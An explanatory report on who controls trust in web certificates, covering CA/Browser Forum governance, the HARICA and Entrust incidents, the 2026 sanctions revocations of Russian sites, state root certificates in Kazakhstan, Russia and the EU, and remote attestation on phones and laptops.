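A company's last resort is to close or leave the country. Levison closed Lavabit, and one CA told Soghoian and Stamm that it had a "kill switch" to wipe its data centre and move elsewhere if it received a court order. Apple withdrew a feature from Britain but kept selling phones there. Leaving is much harder for a company that makes its products in the country or earns much of its revenue there. Companies have removed apps at a state's request to stay in a market.

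The rule of law therefore makes abusive orders easier to expose and resist, but it does not protect against lawful orders, and it protects foreigners less. Soghoian and Stamm noted that US law strictly limits surveillance of Americans but leaves the government free to spy on foreigners abroad. In the British case, US pressure apparently won an exemption for American users, while British users remained covered by the order.

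Obeying the court may also weaken the company's position against the ministry, because the company can no longer say that the software does not exist. In the San Bernardino case, the government dismissed possible future harm to third parties as speculation. The British spokesperson made a stronger argument, that decisions about public safety belong to elected governments and independent judges and not to "the boardrooms of technology companies." This is a good reason for a company to obey its own courts, but it is less helpful to a company that uses one key in a hundred countries, many of which have neither elected governments nor independent judges. Threshold signing, which divides the power to sign among several key holders, could put some of them beyond the ministry's reach, but possibly beyond the court's too.

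## Who decides which certificate authorities are trusted, and who is refused a certificate

The law can force a CA to sign a certificate or forbid it from doing so. In June 2026 the CA GlobalSign began revoking the certificates of Russian companies under Western sanctions, and the companies had to look for another CA that browsers already trusted. Four American organisations, Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft, largely decide which CAs browsers trust.

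### Root programs and the CA/Browser Forum

Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and Google each run a root program. Microsoft's trust list applies on Windows, and Apple's applies on iPhones and Macs. Firefox uses Mozilla's list, which many versions of Linux copy. Chrome used to rely on the Windows list but now has its own, except on iPhones, where it uses Apple's. A site's visitors use all of these browsers and operating systems, so few sites would want a certificate from a CA that is missing from even one of the four lists.

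To get onto a list, a CA submits its root certificate, its audit reports and a public practice statement that describes how it checks applicants and issues certificates. Mozilla invites public comment on each application before its staff decide.

The root programs take most of their rules from the CA/Browser Forum. In its working group on website certificates, a ballot passes if two-thirds of the voting CAs and more than half of the voting browser makers support it, so neither side can impose a rule on the other. Few members vote. Website certificate ballots that the CA/Browser Forum (2026) posted between June and October drew 18 to 27 votes from CAs.

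The Forum cannot punish anyone, but a CA has to follow its rules to stay on browsers' trust lists, as the Swiss CA SwissSign tells its customers. A root program can also add its own rules without a vote.

A company does not need the Forum's permission to keep its own trust list. Huawei, which makes phones with their own browser, applied to join the working group in 2026. The CA/Browser Forum's *2026-09-10 Minutes of the Forum* (2026) include a long discussion of whether the public used this browser, which one member settled by searching the web during the call. Aaron Gable of ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, thought the browser was as good as those of other Android phone makers, but noted that Huawei gave CAs no address for reporting wrongly issued certificates. The group did not approve the application and asked Huawei for more information. Huawei had already added ISRG's roots to its own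 list without telling ISRG.

### Audits and public incident reports

Independent auditors examine every CA each year. DigiNotar passed such audits, and root programs have since asked for more evidence. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) argues for control reports that describe a CA's systems, tests and operational risks in more detail than an ordinary audit report does.

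Much of the supervision of CAs happens in public. A CA that breaks a rule has to publish an incident report, usually on Mozilla's bug tracker, where anyone can question it. Two incidents at HARICA, a CA run by Greek universities, show how strict this supervision can be.

In 2025 Chrome's root program told certificate authorities (CAs) to remove a marker from website certificates by 15 June 2026. The marker allows a certificate to identify the visitor's side of a connection as well as the website. HARICA, a CA, copied the deadline into its practice statement. Chrome later postponed the deadline to March 2027, and HARICA changed its plans but forgot to update the statement. For a month it issued certificates that violated its own statement, although Chrome still allowed them. An outsider noticed on 15 July. HARICA (2026) reports that it revoked 63,525 certificates in 17 minutes on 20 July.

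Chrome's staff were not satisfied, and asked HARICA to show which automated checks compared its certificates with its practice statement. They warned that they would treat promises of more training or human review as "non-responsive". They had also found that HARICA had stopped including the address of an online service for checking revocation, which the statement promised would be in every website certificate. HARICA then announced on Mozilla's tracker that it would replace and revoke all the affected certificates, which went back to 27 March. CESNET, the Czech academic network, told its users in *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) to expect this on 25 July, and to renew even the certificates they had just renewed because of the earlier error.

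Outsiders can check a CA only against what it has published. If a CA could decide which of its commitments were important, outsiders would have to trust it on the others. That is a reason to revoke certificates even for a clerical mistake, although revoking tens of thousands of working certificates looks excessive when neither error seems to have endangered anyone.

### How Entrust lost its place

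Entrust, a long-established North American CA, failed under this kind of scrutiny in 2024. In March it disclosed that thousands of its certificates lacked a required link to its policy documents. It considered the omission harmless, kept issuing such certificates for a time, and then missed the deadline for revoking them. Other incidents followed, and people who read Entrust's old reports found promises it had not kept. HARICA's review of past cases includes an Entrust error from April 2024, made while staff were correcting the practice statement because of other incidents.

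In May, Mozilla published a list of the failures and asked Entrust for a plan. Entrust answered in June, but many participants in the public discussion found the answer inadequate. On 27 June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing a pattern of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Mozilla announced a similar decision a month later, and Apple also stopped trusting new Entrust certificates.

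Unlike at DigiNotar, no intruder had used Entrust's keys, so Google could spare Entrust's customers from having to replace their certificates immediately. Chrome continued to accept certificates issued by a cut-off date, eventually 11 November 2024, until they expired. Because a CA can backdate a certificate, Chrome used timestamps from transparency logs to check when it was issued. Entrust began reselling another CA's certificates, and in 2025 it sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

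No court or government took part, and Entrust had no independent body to appeal to. Google also runs its own CA, Google Trust Services, so it was judging a competitor. The main protections against abuse were that the incidents and most of the argument were public, and that several root programs separately reached the same conclusion.

### How few organisations are involved

Browsers trust dozens of CAs, but a handful issue most certificates. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) reports which CAs had issued the certificates of about 165,000 sites under Russia's .ru domain in June 2026. Let's Encrypt accounted for about 74% of the sites, GlobalSign for 13.4%, Google Trust Services for 7.4%, and all other CAs for about 5%. GlobalSign's share of websites worldwide was about 1%, so Russia was unusually dependent on it.

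Counts of newly issued certificates look even more lopsided. In figures from the internet company Cloudflare that a reader added to IPinfo's page, Let's Encrypt accounts for 91% of recent .ru certificates and GlobalSign for 0.7%. These counts exaggerate the difference because Let's Encrypt's certificates are short-lived, so its customers renew them more often.

Control of the lists of trusted CAs is even more concentrated. Chrome accounts for well over half of the world's web browsing, and most of the rest is done in browsers that use one of the other three lists. All four root programs are in the United States. ISRG and Google are also American, and ServerNews' *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026) describes GlobalSign as a Belgian-registered company owned by the Japanese company GMO. The three CAs behind 95%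 of .ru sites must therefore all obey US or EU sanctions law.

### The Russian revocations of 2026

Russia's largest banks had already lost their certificates once, in March 2022. After the invasion of Ukraine, the American CA Thawte revoked the certificates of sanctioned banks such as VTB, as ValdikSS pointed out in *Russia preparing for MitM* (2022), a Mozilla mailing list discussion. The banks then moved to GlobalSign, according to Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026).

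GlobalSign began its own revocations on 13 June 2026. Antipov's *GlobalSign начал отзывать SSL-сертификаты у российских компаний* (2026), published that day on the Russian site SecurityLab, estimated that 15,000 to 20,000 domains were affected. IPinfo counted about 22,000 .ru domains with GlobalSign certificates at the time, so the estimate would cover most of GlobalSign's Russian sites. Some customers had already left, as IPinfo had counted about 30,000 such domains in October 2025.

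SecurityLab reported a second wave on 18 June, in Antipov's *Сломанный HTTPS и предупреждения в браузерах* (2026). It affected 310 domains at 44 companies, including Gazprombank and the oil company Rosneft, according to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers*.

Several of the banks turned to HARICA, which in early July refused to revoke their certificates. HARICA issues certificates through an automated self-service system that checks only whether the customer controls the domain, so the certificates identify only the domain. It argued that it was not "the competent authority to make these legal attributions", meaning that it was not for a CA to decide whether a domain belonged to a sanctioned company.

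Mediazona reports that on 27 July, Greece's supervisor for CAs under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identity and signatures, appeared to confirm that the disputed certificates were gone. The supervisor also referred the case to the country's financial sanctions unit. It is unclear whether HARICA changed its mind and, if it did, who made it do so. The week before, HARICA had been revoking certificates in bulk because of its own clerical errors. No source connects those revocations with sanctions, but they happened so close to the dispute that a revocation date in late July does not show why HARICA revoked a particular certificate.

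Within days the companies had moved again, to TrustAsia, a Chinese CA that the major browsers trust. On 31 July Sber, VTB and five other large banks were using its certificates. By 3 August the banks had begun switching to certificates from the Russian state's root, which no major browser accepts. T-Bank switched only an older address and kept a Let's Encrypt certificate on its main site, although ServerNews had reported in June that Let's Encrypt no longer served sanctioned organisations. An automated CA that checks only domains can easily miss a customer it is supposed to refuse.

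In early November GlobalSign told Rucentre, a Russian domain registrar, that it was preparing another wave of revocations. Kommersant's *У российских сайтов вновь начали отзывать сертификаты безопасности* (2026) says the wave could affect dozens of organisations, mainly ones on EU and US sanctions lists. Since June, GlobalSign and other foreign CAs had revoked about 11,000 certificates at 1,300 Russian organisations. The headline of CNews' *Chrome и Firefox перестанут открывать еще 11 тысяч российских сайтов. Лишают SSL-сертификатов* (2026) presents the 11,000 as sites still to be cut off, but the article itself, like Kommersant's, gives that number as the total for past revocations. The total is lower than the June estimate, possibly because one certificate can cover several domains or because the estimate included sites that were only at risk.

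At the end of November, the revocations spread to Russian businesses abroad, with foreign CAs revoking 220 certificates, according to Antipov's *Санкции догнали российский бизнес за рубежом. Иностранные центры отозвали 220 SSL-сертификатов* (2026).

### Did the Forum's rules require it?

GlobalSign's Russian branch said that it could not influence the decision, which it attributed to new CA/Browser Forum rules. TechRadar reported that these rules took effect on 4 May and made sanctions screening, previously optional, mandatory for CAs. Kommersant and CNews also attributed the revocations to the Forum. Little in the Forum's own texts supports this account.

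The CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2026) include a rule about sanctions. Extended validation (EV) certificates are a minority product for which the CA verifies the legal identity of the organisation behind a site, as well as its control of the domain. Before issuing one, the CA must check whether the applicant, or anyone who signs or approves the request, is on a government list that bars the CA from doing business with them. For a CA with operations in the United States, these are the Treasury's list of blocked persons and two Commerce Department lists; a CA with operations in another country must check that country's equivalents. The CA must also refuse applicants based in any country with which the law of the CA's own country forbids trade.

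The date of 4 May comes from the same guidelines, since version 2.0.2 took effect that day. But that version came from a ballot that Certum, a Polish CA, proposed to tidy up the Forum's documents. Aleksieieva, who works for Certum, summarised the changes in *Discussion Period Begins* (2026) as corrected links, clearer definitions, repaired numbering and a few small adjustments to requirements. Her summary does not mention sanctions. HARICA endorsed the ballot and TrustAsia voted for it, which would have been odd if they had understood it as an order to drop Russian customers.

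Even the date seems to have been accidental. The ballot passed in February, but on 1 April the working group's chair, Zacharopoulos, discovered that members had never received the EV text for the required review of patent claims. He apologised in *Notice of Review Period* (2026) and proposed withdrawing the new version until they had reviewed it.

The Forum has a nearly identical rule, *Denied Lists and Other Legal Block Lists*, for EV code-signing certificates, which identify the publisher of a program. Neither rule applies to ordinary certificates that only tie a key to a domain, or to those that name an organisation without the full EV checks. No ballot that the Forum listed between June and October 2026 had a title about sanctions.

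ServerNews described the certificates that GlobalSign revoked in June as EV certificates, which would fit the rule. However, the rule requires CAs to refuse new certificates to certain applicants, not to revoke old ones. EV certificates are also too rare to easily account for 15,000 or more domains. The new version may have prompted GlobalSign to review its customers, but the likelier reason for the revocations is sanctions law, which applies to GlobalSign regardless of the Forum.

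### Ordinary compliance or a political act?

Sanctions law makes no general exception for CAs. Americans generally may not transact with anyone on the US Treasury's list of blocked persons (OFAC, 2024). EU law forbids making funds or economic resources available to listed companies. According to the law firm Noerr, the EU added 168 organisations to its list in July 2026, many of them banks. A Belgian company that sells a certificate to one of these banks runs the same kind of risk as one that sells it computers.

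HARICA's objection is partly convincing. It is doubtful whether a free certificate that names only a domain counts as an economic resource, and it makes sense to leave that question to a sanctions authority. HARICA's claim that it could not know whom it was serving is less convincing. An automated system may not recognise a famous bank's domain, but HARICA's staff certainly could once someone had complained.

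Critics of the revocations say that certificates should be neutral. One passage in the EV guidelines seems to support this view, stating that a certificate gives no assurance that its owner "complies with applicable laws". Refusing a sanctioned bank a certificate makes it harder to prove that its website is authentic, for the sake of a foreign policy unrelated to authenticity. A defender could answer that the CA makes no judgement of its own, because governments write and publish the sanctions lists, and companies can challenge a listing in court.

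That defence does not cover CAs that go further than the law. Certum stopped issuing any certificates to citizens of Russia and Belarus. In *Inquiry on "Acceptable" CA criteria, after remove of non-discrimination clause*, Ivan (2025) complained to Mozilla that Certum had refused him a certificate for signing email because he was Belarusian, although he lived legally in Poland and was on no sanctions list. Ben Wilson of Mozilla's root program replied that its policy had never contained a clause against discrimination. He said that Mozilla did not directly control CAs' practices but did consider whether they were fair, and he offered to look into the case. Root programs have no explicit rule about whom a CA may turn away, although they can end a CA's business over a missing link in a certificate.

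Critics also warn that refusals drive sites towards the state. GreatFire's *Well-intentioned decisions have just made it easier for Putin* made this argument in 2022, when Russia set up its root. Foreign browsers did not accept the root, so Russians would have to use a Russian browser or install it themselves to reach their bank. The events of 2026 partly support this argument, since the revocations apparently did more to spread the state's certificates among big banks than four years of official encouragement. In June IPinfo found only 17 websites in its data with certificates from the state's CA, but by early August seven large banks had begun to use it.

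Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which has an obvious interest in the matter, called the affected Russian systems "ideal targets for hacker attacks", TechRadar reports, and estimated that a large company might need six months and up to 50 million roubles to rebuild its systems. If the service is right, bank customers who are not on any sanctions list are less safe than before. If its lawyers thought the law allowed it, GlobalSign could have reduced the disruption by refusing renewals and letting existing certificates expire, which would have given customers up to several months to find replacements.

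Sanctioned companies did find other CAs, at least for a time. But these revocations affected specific companies, most of them customers of a CA with 13.4% of .ru sites. Let's Encrypt and Google Trust Services together serve about 81% of .ru sites. If the US government forbade American companies to issue certificates to any site in Russia, those sites would have to find a new CA within months, and most of the alternatives are subject to American or European law.

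## National root certificates in Kazakhstan, Russia and the European Union

A national root is a root certificate that a state controls and asks or requires its citizens, or the makers of their software, to trust. Russia set up its own CA in 2022, when its websites were losing their foreign certificates. Kazakhstan had already created one to read encrypted traffic. Both governments then had to get people's browsers to accept the new root.

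Some national roots serve ordinary purposes. The Dutch state had one for its public services, and India's Controller of Certifying Authorities had one on the Windows trust list. Like any other root, a national root enables interception only if the user's software accepts it and the state controls a point on the network between the user and the site. Without an accepted root, a government can block the connection but not read it. Most governments can gain control of such a point at home by giving orders to internet providers, so whether they can intercept traffic usually depends on whether the software accepts the root.

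### Kazakhstan asks Mozilla, then its citizens

In November 2015 Kazakhstan amended its communications law to make internet providers use a "national security certificate" for traffic to and from foreign sites. The aim was to let the government decrypt this traffic, according to *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020). State-owned Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest provider, announced that it would start using the certificate on 1 January 2016. Several organisations sued, and the plan was not carried out.

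The State Technical Service, which answers to the country's main security agency, also asked Mozilla to add a Kazakh root to Firefox's trust list. Qurium's *Kazakhstan imposes users to install government controlled certificate (FAQ)* quotes the application's stated purpose, to "create a common space of trust", and complains that it mentioned only secure government services. Mozilla refused in 2016. The CA lacked the required audits, and there was evidence that someone had already used the certificate for interception, a Mozilla spokesperson said in CPJ's *Kazakhstan’s move to control internet prompts censorship, surveillance concerns*, an article from the Committee to Protect Journalists. (Sundara Raman and colleagues mention only a concern that the state would use it that way.)

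If Mozilla had agreed, every copy of Firefox would have accepted the root certificate without its user doing anything. Because Mozilla refused, the government needed each user to install it. On 17 July 2019 internet providers began telling customers to install the certificate on every phone, tablet and laptop. In a text message, the mobile company Tele2 cited the communications law and warned customers of "problems while accessing certain Internet resources" without the certificate.

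The Kazakh political scientist Adil Nurmakov told CPJ that individuals had no legal duty to install the certificate. But most of the sites the state was intercepting required browsers to use encryption. When the state intercepted a connection to one of these sites, a browser without the certificate refused to load the site and gave the user no way to click past the warning.

The certificate also exposed people to attackers other than the state. CPJ relays a report that some users had to download it over an unencrypted connection, which would have let a hacker substitute a different root. For the first few days, the system's false certificates had 1,024-bit keys, which Sundara Raman and colleagues thought many states could probably break.

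### How researchers measured the interception

The first public report came from u643384, a Firefox user in Kazakhstan, who wrote on Mozilla's bug tracker that every provider in the country had started intercepting all encrypted web traffic (*MITM on all HTTPS traffic in Kazakhstan*). Another contributor soon noticed that only one of 51 measuring devices there had received a false certificate for Facebook.

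Sundara Raman and colleagues investigated what triggered the interception. They tested Google and Facebook from two rented servers in Kazakhstan and from 52 devices of the same measurement network, and only two of the devices received false certificates. They also sent requests from abroad to 82 Kazakh web servers, most probably belonging to large organisations. Six appeared to return certificates signed by the state's CA, but only when the request named certain popular sites.

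This happened because a browser sends the name of the requested site, unencrypted, at the start of a connection. The interception system read that name and intercepted the connection if the name was on a list, even if the server had nothing to do with the site. It did this to connections entering Kazakhstan as well as those leaving it. The researchers could therefore connect from North America to a server in Kazakhstan, request google.com and see whether a false certificate came back. They did not need help from anyone in Kazakhstan, whom the authorities might have punished.

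On 22 July the researchers ran this test on all 6,736 servers in the country that had a valid certificate. Connections from North America triggered the interception for 459 of them (7%), and connections from inside Kazakhstan did so for 1,598 (24%). These figures give a rough idea of how many network routes ran through the interception equipment, but not of what share of the country's traffic or population was affected. To locate the equipment, the researchers sent packets that expired after a set number of steps along the route and recorded how many steps it took to trigger a false certificate. Nearly all the routes led to the same few points in Kazakhtelecom's network.

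Of the 10,000 most popular domains, 37 triggered the system. Google owned 20 of them, Facebook seven, and the Russian internet company Mail.Ru seven. Twitter was among the other three. The government had said the certificate would protect people from fraud, hacking and illegal content, but the list consists mostly of social networks, mail and messaging services, so it looks much more like a list for surveillance.

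The interception could also have been used for censorship. An ordinary filter can detect only the name of an encrypted site, so it has to block all of Facebook or none of it. Interception reveals which page a user requests, so a censor can block single pages. A contributor to the Mozilla discussion wrote that some people who had installed the certificate got a block page at certain Facebook addresses. Sundara Raman and colleagues found no altered content in their tests, but they could not rule out selective changes.

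From 23 July the researchers tested the servers every ten minutes. The system stopped on 26 July, resumed four days later and shut down on 7 August, after 21 days of intermittent use. Nobody outside the services concerned knows how many people it affected. The researchers asked several of these services for their data, but none would share it.

### The browsers overrule their users

On 21 August, two weeks after the interception stopped, Firefox, Chrome and Safari began rejecting the Kazakh root even on devices where the user had installed it. In 2016, Mozilla had only refused to add the root to its default list.

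Browsers normally accept a root certificate that the user adds. Whalley (2019), in *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan*, explained that Chrome does so because developers need to inspect their own connections and companies monitor their internal traffic. Whalley added that nobody should use the feature to intercept traffic on the public internet. According to Mozilla's *Protecting our Users in Kazakhstan* (2019), people there did not have "a meaningful choice" about the certificate.

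Contributors to the bug tracker had argued over this for weeks. Some wanted Firefox to display a prominent warning and let the user decide. A Kazakh citizen replied that most people, especially the elderly, would ignore it. Others feared that the government would ban Firefox or push people towards its own browser, and one objected on principle to limiting what users can change in their browsers.

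The Kazakh citizen had the better argument, at least in this case, because a warning helps only people who can act on it, and these users would have lost access to Google and Facebook if they had heeded it. Blocking the root did them little harm because the interception had already stopped. It also made a second attempt less attractive, since installing the old root would no longer restore access to the blocked sites. But the block applied to only one root, and a state can generate another in minutes.

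The government called the project a successful pilot that it might repeat, according to EFF. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* (2020) reported that the law behind the certificate remained in place.

The second attempt came in December 2020, as a cybersecurity exercise in the capital. According to the news article *Kazakhstan*, the National Security Committee announced that people might have trouble reaching some foreign sites and could avoid this by installing a security certificate. On 18 December, Erwin and Wilson (2020) announced in *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan* that Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft would block the certificate, and advised anyone who had installed it to remove it and change every password.

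OONI's *Kazakhstan* found that interception continued. Between 2021 and 2024, volunteers who tested their own connections for the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) received false certificates for at least 14 domains on at least 19 networks. Seven intermediate CAs under four roots issued the certificates. A browser that accepts none of these roots would refuse the connection, so for most people the effect may have been closer to blocking than to surveillance. Kazakhstan also blocks sites without using certificates, by letting the connection time out once the browser has sent the site's name. OONI found at least 17 news sites and 73 sites for circumvention tools blocked in the year to June 2024.

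### Russia's root and the banks

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development launched the Russian Trusted Root CA in March 2022, when foreign CAs were dropping sanctioned banks as customers. The ministry offered site owners a free replacement certificate within five working days, and two browsers recognised the new CA, according to TechRadar's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions*. EFF acknowledged that people might need to install the root or switch browsers to reach government services and sites affected by sanctions, but warned that the root, which is valid for ten years, prepared the way for "a decade of digital surveillance".

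In July 2026, the ministry urged people to install the state's certificates from the state services portal, saying that this was safe and would not affect their devices (Meduza, *It's safe and it won't affect your device*, 2026). Adoption had been slow for four years, and seven large banks began moving to the certificates shortly after the ministry's appeal.

The ministry's assurance leaves out the main risk, which is that someone who installs the root to reach a bank also lets the ministry issue certificates their browser will accept for Gmail, iCloud or a foreign news site. Mediazona adds that the state already has the network access it would need to exploit this, because its filtering equipment sits on Russian internet providers' lines and its name servers can direct a browser to a machine of its choosing. A cautious customer can limit the risk by using Yandex Browser, which has the root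 built in, only for the bank.

### State certificates inside Russian apps

A phone app can carry its own list of trusted roots, so someone who has never installed the state's root may still use apps that accept it. Tolley and colleagues looked for that root in apps from RuStore, a Russian app store promoted as a replacement for Google Play. They found 1,535 apps by crawling the store's pages, and could download and unpack 1,394 of them. They then searched each app's files for certificates and for settings that change which roots the app trusts.

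Of the 1,394 apps, 399 (28.6%) contained the Russian root or the intermediate certificate below it. These included all 27 apps from Yandex, all six from the social media company VK and 12 of the 15 from the online shop Ozon. In 81 apps, the certificate was in a file with the same name and location, which suggests that many developers got it with a shared software component rather than adding it deliberately.

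Popular apps were more likely to include the state certificates. Among the 100 most downloaded apps, those with the certificates accounted for 81.4% of downloads. The figure is approximate because RuStore displays rounded download counts, and the figure measures downloads rather than people.

The study shows that the apps contain the certificates, but not that anyone has used them to intercept traffic. Tolley and colleagues examined the apps' files without running them, and some apps may never use the certificate they contain. Only 130 of the 399 apps had a settings file that explicitly named additional roots to trust, although others could load a root through their code. Many of the apps also showed signs of pinning, which can make an app reject a false certificate. However, Tolley and colleagues cite earlier tests by another researcher, Konyukhov, in which several widely used Russian apps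 accepted certificates issued under the state's root.

How much this matters also depends on what an app connects to. Ozon's app mostly needs to reach Ozon, a company in Russia that the state can order to hand over its data. Intercepting the app's traffic would let the state collect data secretly, but would otherwise give it little that it could not get from the company. Apps that open foreign sites, above all Yandex Browser, are more serious cases because the Russian state cannot simply order Google to hand over a user's mail.

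### Why browsers have not blocked the Russian root

In mid-November 2026, sites with the Russian state's certificates still did not open properly in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, according to CNews. Four browser makers had blocked Kazakhstan's root even for people who had installed it, but there had been no report of any browser maker doing the same to Russia's.

The cases differ in a way that could justify this. Kazakhstan used its certificate to impersonate Google and Facebook, and nobody needed it for anything else. Russia's root signs genuine certificates for banks that have trouble getting them from other CAs, and there is no public evidence that the state has used it for interception. If Chrome blocked Russia's root, customers would have to reach these banks through a browser that accepts it, and might then use that browser for everything else.

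In 2022, a contributor to the Mozilla mailing list discussion *Russia preparing for MitM* proposed a compromise in which Firefox would accept the root only for addresses ending in .ru. The contributor thought this would eliminate the danger of interception. ValdikSS answered that the ministry's CA did not meet the technical and policy requirements for any browser's trust list. He also expected the state to keep blocking sites it disliked rather than attempt such blatant interception.

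The proposal deserved more attention than it got. The limit would prevent the ministry from impersonating Gmail in Firefox, and Google had imposed a similar one on India's root in 2014. The ministry could still intercept traffic by impersonating any .ru site, including one run by its critics. Adding the root to the default list would also require browser makers to exempt a government from the rules under which Entrust lost its business. A browser could avoid this by leaving the root off the list and applying the limit only to copies that users had installed themselves. Bank customers could then use Chrome or Firefox with much less risk.

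### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

The European Union instead placed a duty on browser makers. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation had created qualified website authentication certificates, which name the person or company behind a site. The CAs that issue them are mostly private and supervised by a national authority, and each member state publishes a list of the CAs it has approved. The 2014 regulation did not require browsers to accept these CAs. Browsers had also stopped prominently displaying the names in such certificates, because research suggested that users hardly noticed them.

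In 2021, the European Commission proposed changing this, and the revised regulation came into force in May 2024. Under Article 45, qualified certificates "shall be recognised by providers of web-browsers", which must also display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. Small browser companies are exempt for their first five years. The article also prohibits mandatory requirements for these certificates beyond those in the regulation.

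Under Article 45a, a browser maker may take precautionary measures only if it has "substantiated concerns" about a breach of security or a loss of integrity affecting an identified certificate or set of certificates. It must report the measures to the Commission, the national supervisor and the CA. If the supervisor investigates and does not withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

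Under the proposal, governments would mostly approve CAs rather than run them, so EFF's 2022 description of it as a plan to "mandate government CAs in browsers" was imprecise. Several hundred security researchers objected to this power of approval in an open letter in November 2023, shortly before the final negotiations. They argued that any member state could approve a CA and get it to issue false certificates, which browsers throughout the Union would have to accept. They also feared that the ban on further requirements would stop browsers from requiring safeguards such as transparency logs.

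The Commission replied that the article concerned displaying identity and had nothing to do with surveillance. The negotiators added a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the regulation, saying that browser makers remain free to secure web traffic with the technology they consider best. In a statement accompanying the final text, the Commission said it did not read Article 45 as restricting how browsers set up encrypted connections or authenticate the keys for them.

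If that reading holds, most of the danger disappears, because a browser could use its own trust list to secure the connection and the EU's lists only to decide whether to display a company's name. A European technical standard describes a version of this in which a site has an ordinary certificate for encryption and a separate qualified one for its identity. A dishonest CA could then make a browser show the wrong name, but could not help anyone read the traffic. But the support for this reading is in a recital and a statement, while the duty to recognise the certificates is in the article itself. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its provisions.

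The limits on precautionary measures would matter most if a court took the broader view that browsers must also accept these certificates for securing the connection. Distrusting DigiNotar would be hard to justify under those limits, because nobody could list all its false certificates and it is unclear whether an identified set can include everything a CA has ever issued. Distrusting Entrust would be even harder to justify, since its case involved no breach of security.

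### Who can remove the root

| | Kazakhstan | Russia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove or block the root | Browser makers, who have done so twice; users can also delete it | Browser makers, for their own products; users can delete a root they installed, but not one inside an app | National supervisors, by withdrawing a CA's approval; browser makers only within the limits of Article 45a |
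| Who has to accept it | Nobody by law in 2019, but users who refused lost access to the intercepted sites | Customers who want to reach certain banks online, unless they use a browser or app that already accepts it | Browser makers, apart from small new ones |
| What a user can do | Use a VPN or the Tor Browser | Keep the root off the device and use a separate browser for the bank | Complain to a supervisor or go to court |

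Four American companies protected Kazakh users, who had no say in choosing them. The companies are not accountable to Kazakh voters or courts. The EU can reasonably want public authorities to have some power over which root certificates are trusted, and European users have remedies against their governments that Kazakh users lack.

But those remedies work slowly, and an interceptor can collect passwords within hours. They are also weakest when a government is behind the false certificate. The supervisor that investigates a browser maker's complaint belongs to the member state where the CA is based, which may be the state that ordered the interception. A user in another member state would have to rely on that supervisor's independence, or on the browser maker's willingness to keep blocking the certificate after the supervisor asks it to stop.

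## Remote attestation and devices that run only approved software

When Kazakhstan wanted browsers to trust its root certificate, the browser makers could refuse because they controlled the list of trusted certificates. In remote attestation, the user does not control what the server accepts, and the server may reject an uncompromised phone because its owner has replaced the manufacturer's operating system.

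### An attestation step by step

Suppose a bank wants to know what software a customer's laptop is running. The laptop has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and records what the computer loads at start-up. The tutorial *Remote Attestation*, by Asokan and Paverd, explains how the TPM reports to the bank. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz and colleagues and published by the internet standards body IETF, describes an architecture for attestation and sets out who does what.

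1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The owner cannot read the private key. The manufacturer has the power at this step, because verifiers believe only chips that it has certified.
2. At start-up, each program hashes the next one before starting it. Code in read-only memory hashes the boot loader, which then hashes the core of the operating system. The chip combines each hash with the value it already holds. It starts from 0, so after the first program it holds H(0 | m₁) and after the second H(H(0 | m₁) | m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the programs' hashes, H is the hash function and | means joining two strings. Software can add to this record but not erase it, so malware that loads during start-up cannot hide that it did. Whoever wrote the read-only code controls how the record begins.
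3. The bank's server sends a random number, called a challenge. Without it, malware could resend a report that the chip had signed when the laptop was clean. The bank decides when to ask.
4. The chip signs the challenge together with the recorded values. The owner can decline to send this report but cannot change it. The chip signs with a separate key so that services cannot track the laptop by its factory key, and anonymous attestation schemes can hide its identity further.
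5. A verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the values with a database of approved ones, which typically come from the manufacturer. Whoever compiles the database decides which systems count as healthy.
6. The bank, as the relying party, reads the verdict and decides whether to serve the customer, ask for more proof or refuse.

Outsiders know least about what happens at the factory. In *Security considerations of remote attestation (RFC9334)*, a mailing list discussion, an engineer posting as lgl (2024) recalled a project in which the challenge took a few months to design and build, but the key system took years and multimillion-dollar contracts to set up because it affected the factory floor. The engineer added that manufacturers' methods are often proprietary.

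Asokan and Paverd point out that a complete database of good values is also very hard to maintain, because there are very many software packages and they change with every update. The report covers only what the computer loaded at the start, so an attacker who hijacks a running program leaves the recorded values unchanged.

### Reporting and blocking

Secure boot and app signing can block software on a device, but attestation by itself cannot. In secure boot, the code that starts the device checks the operating system's signature and loads the system only if the signature is acceptable. In app signing, the operating system makes the same kind of check before installing or running an app. The iPhone uses both, which is why the FBI needed Apple's signature to run its own software on Farook's phone.

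Google's Pixel phones let their owners unlock the boot loader and install another operating system, such as GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused system built on Android's open-source code. Owners can then lock the boot loader again, and the phone accepts only software with GrapheneOS's signature. Secure boot does not prevent the switch, but the phone's hardware can report whose key signed the system, so a bank can still refuse the phone.

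### Play Integrity and App Attest

Android developers who do not want to run a verifier can use Google's Play Integrity, which checks the phone and returns a signed verdict. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three levels of verdict, which have relied on protected hardware since May 2025.

| Verdict | What the phone needs | Can a system without Google's certification pass? |
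|---|---|---|
| Basic integrity | To be a physical Android device with a hardware attestation key; the boot loader may be unlocked | Yes |
| Device integrity | A locked boot loader and a manufacturer's system that Google has certified | No |
| Strong integrity | Device integrity, plus security updates within the last year | No |

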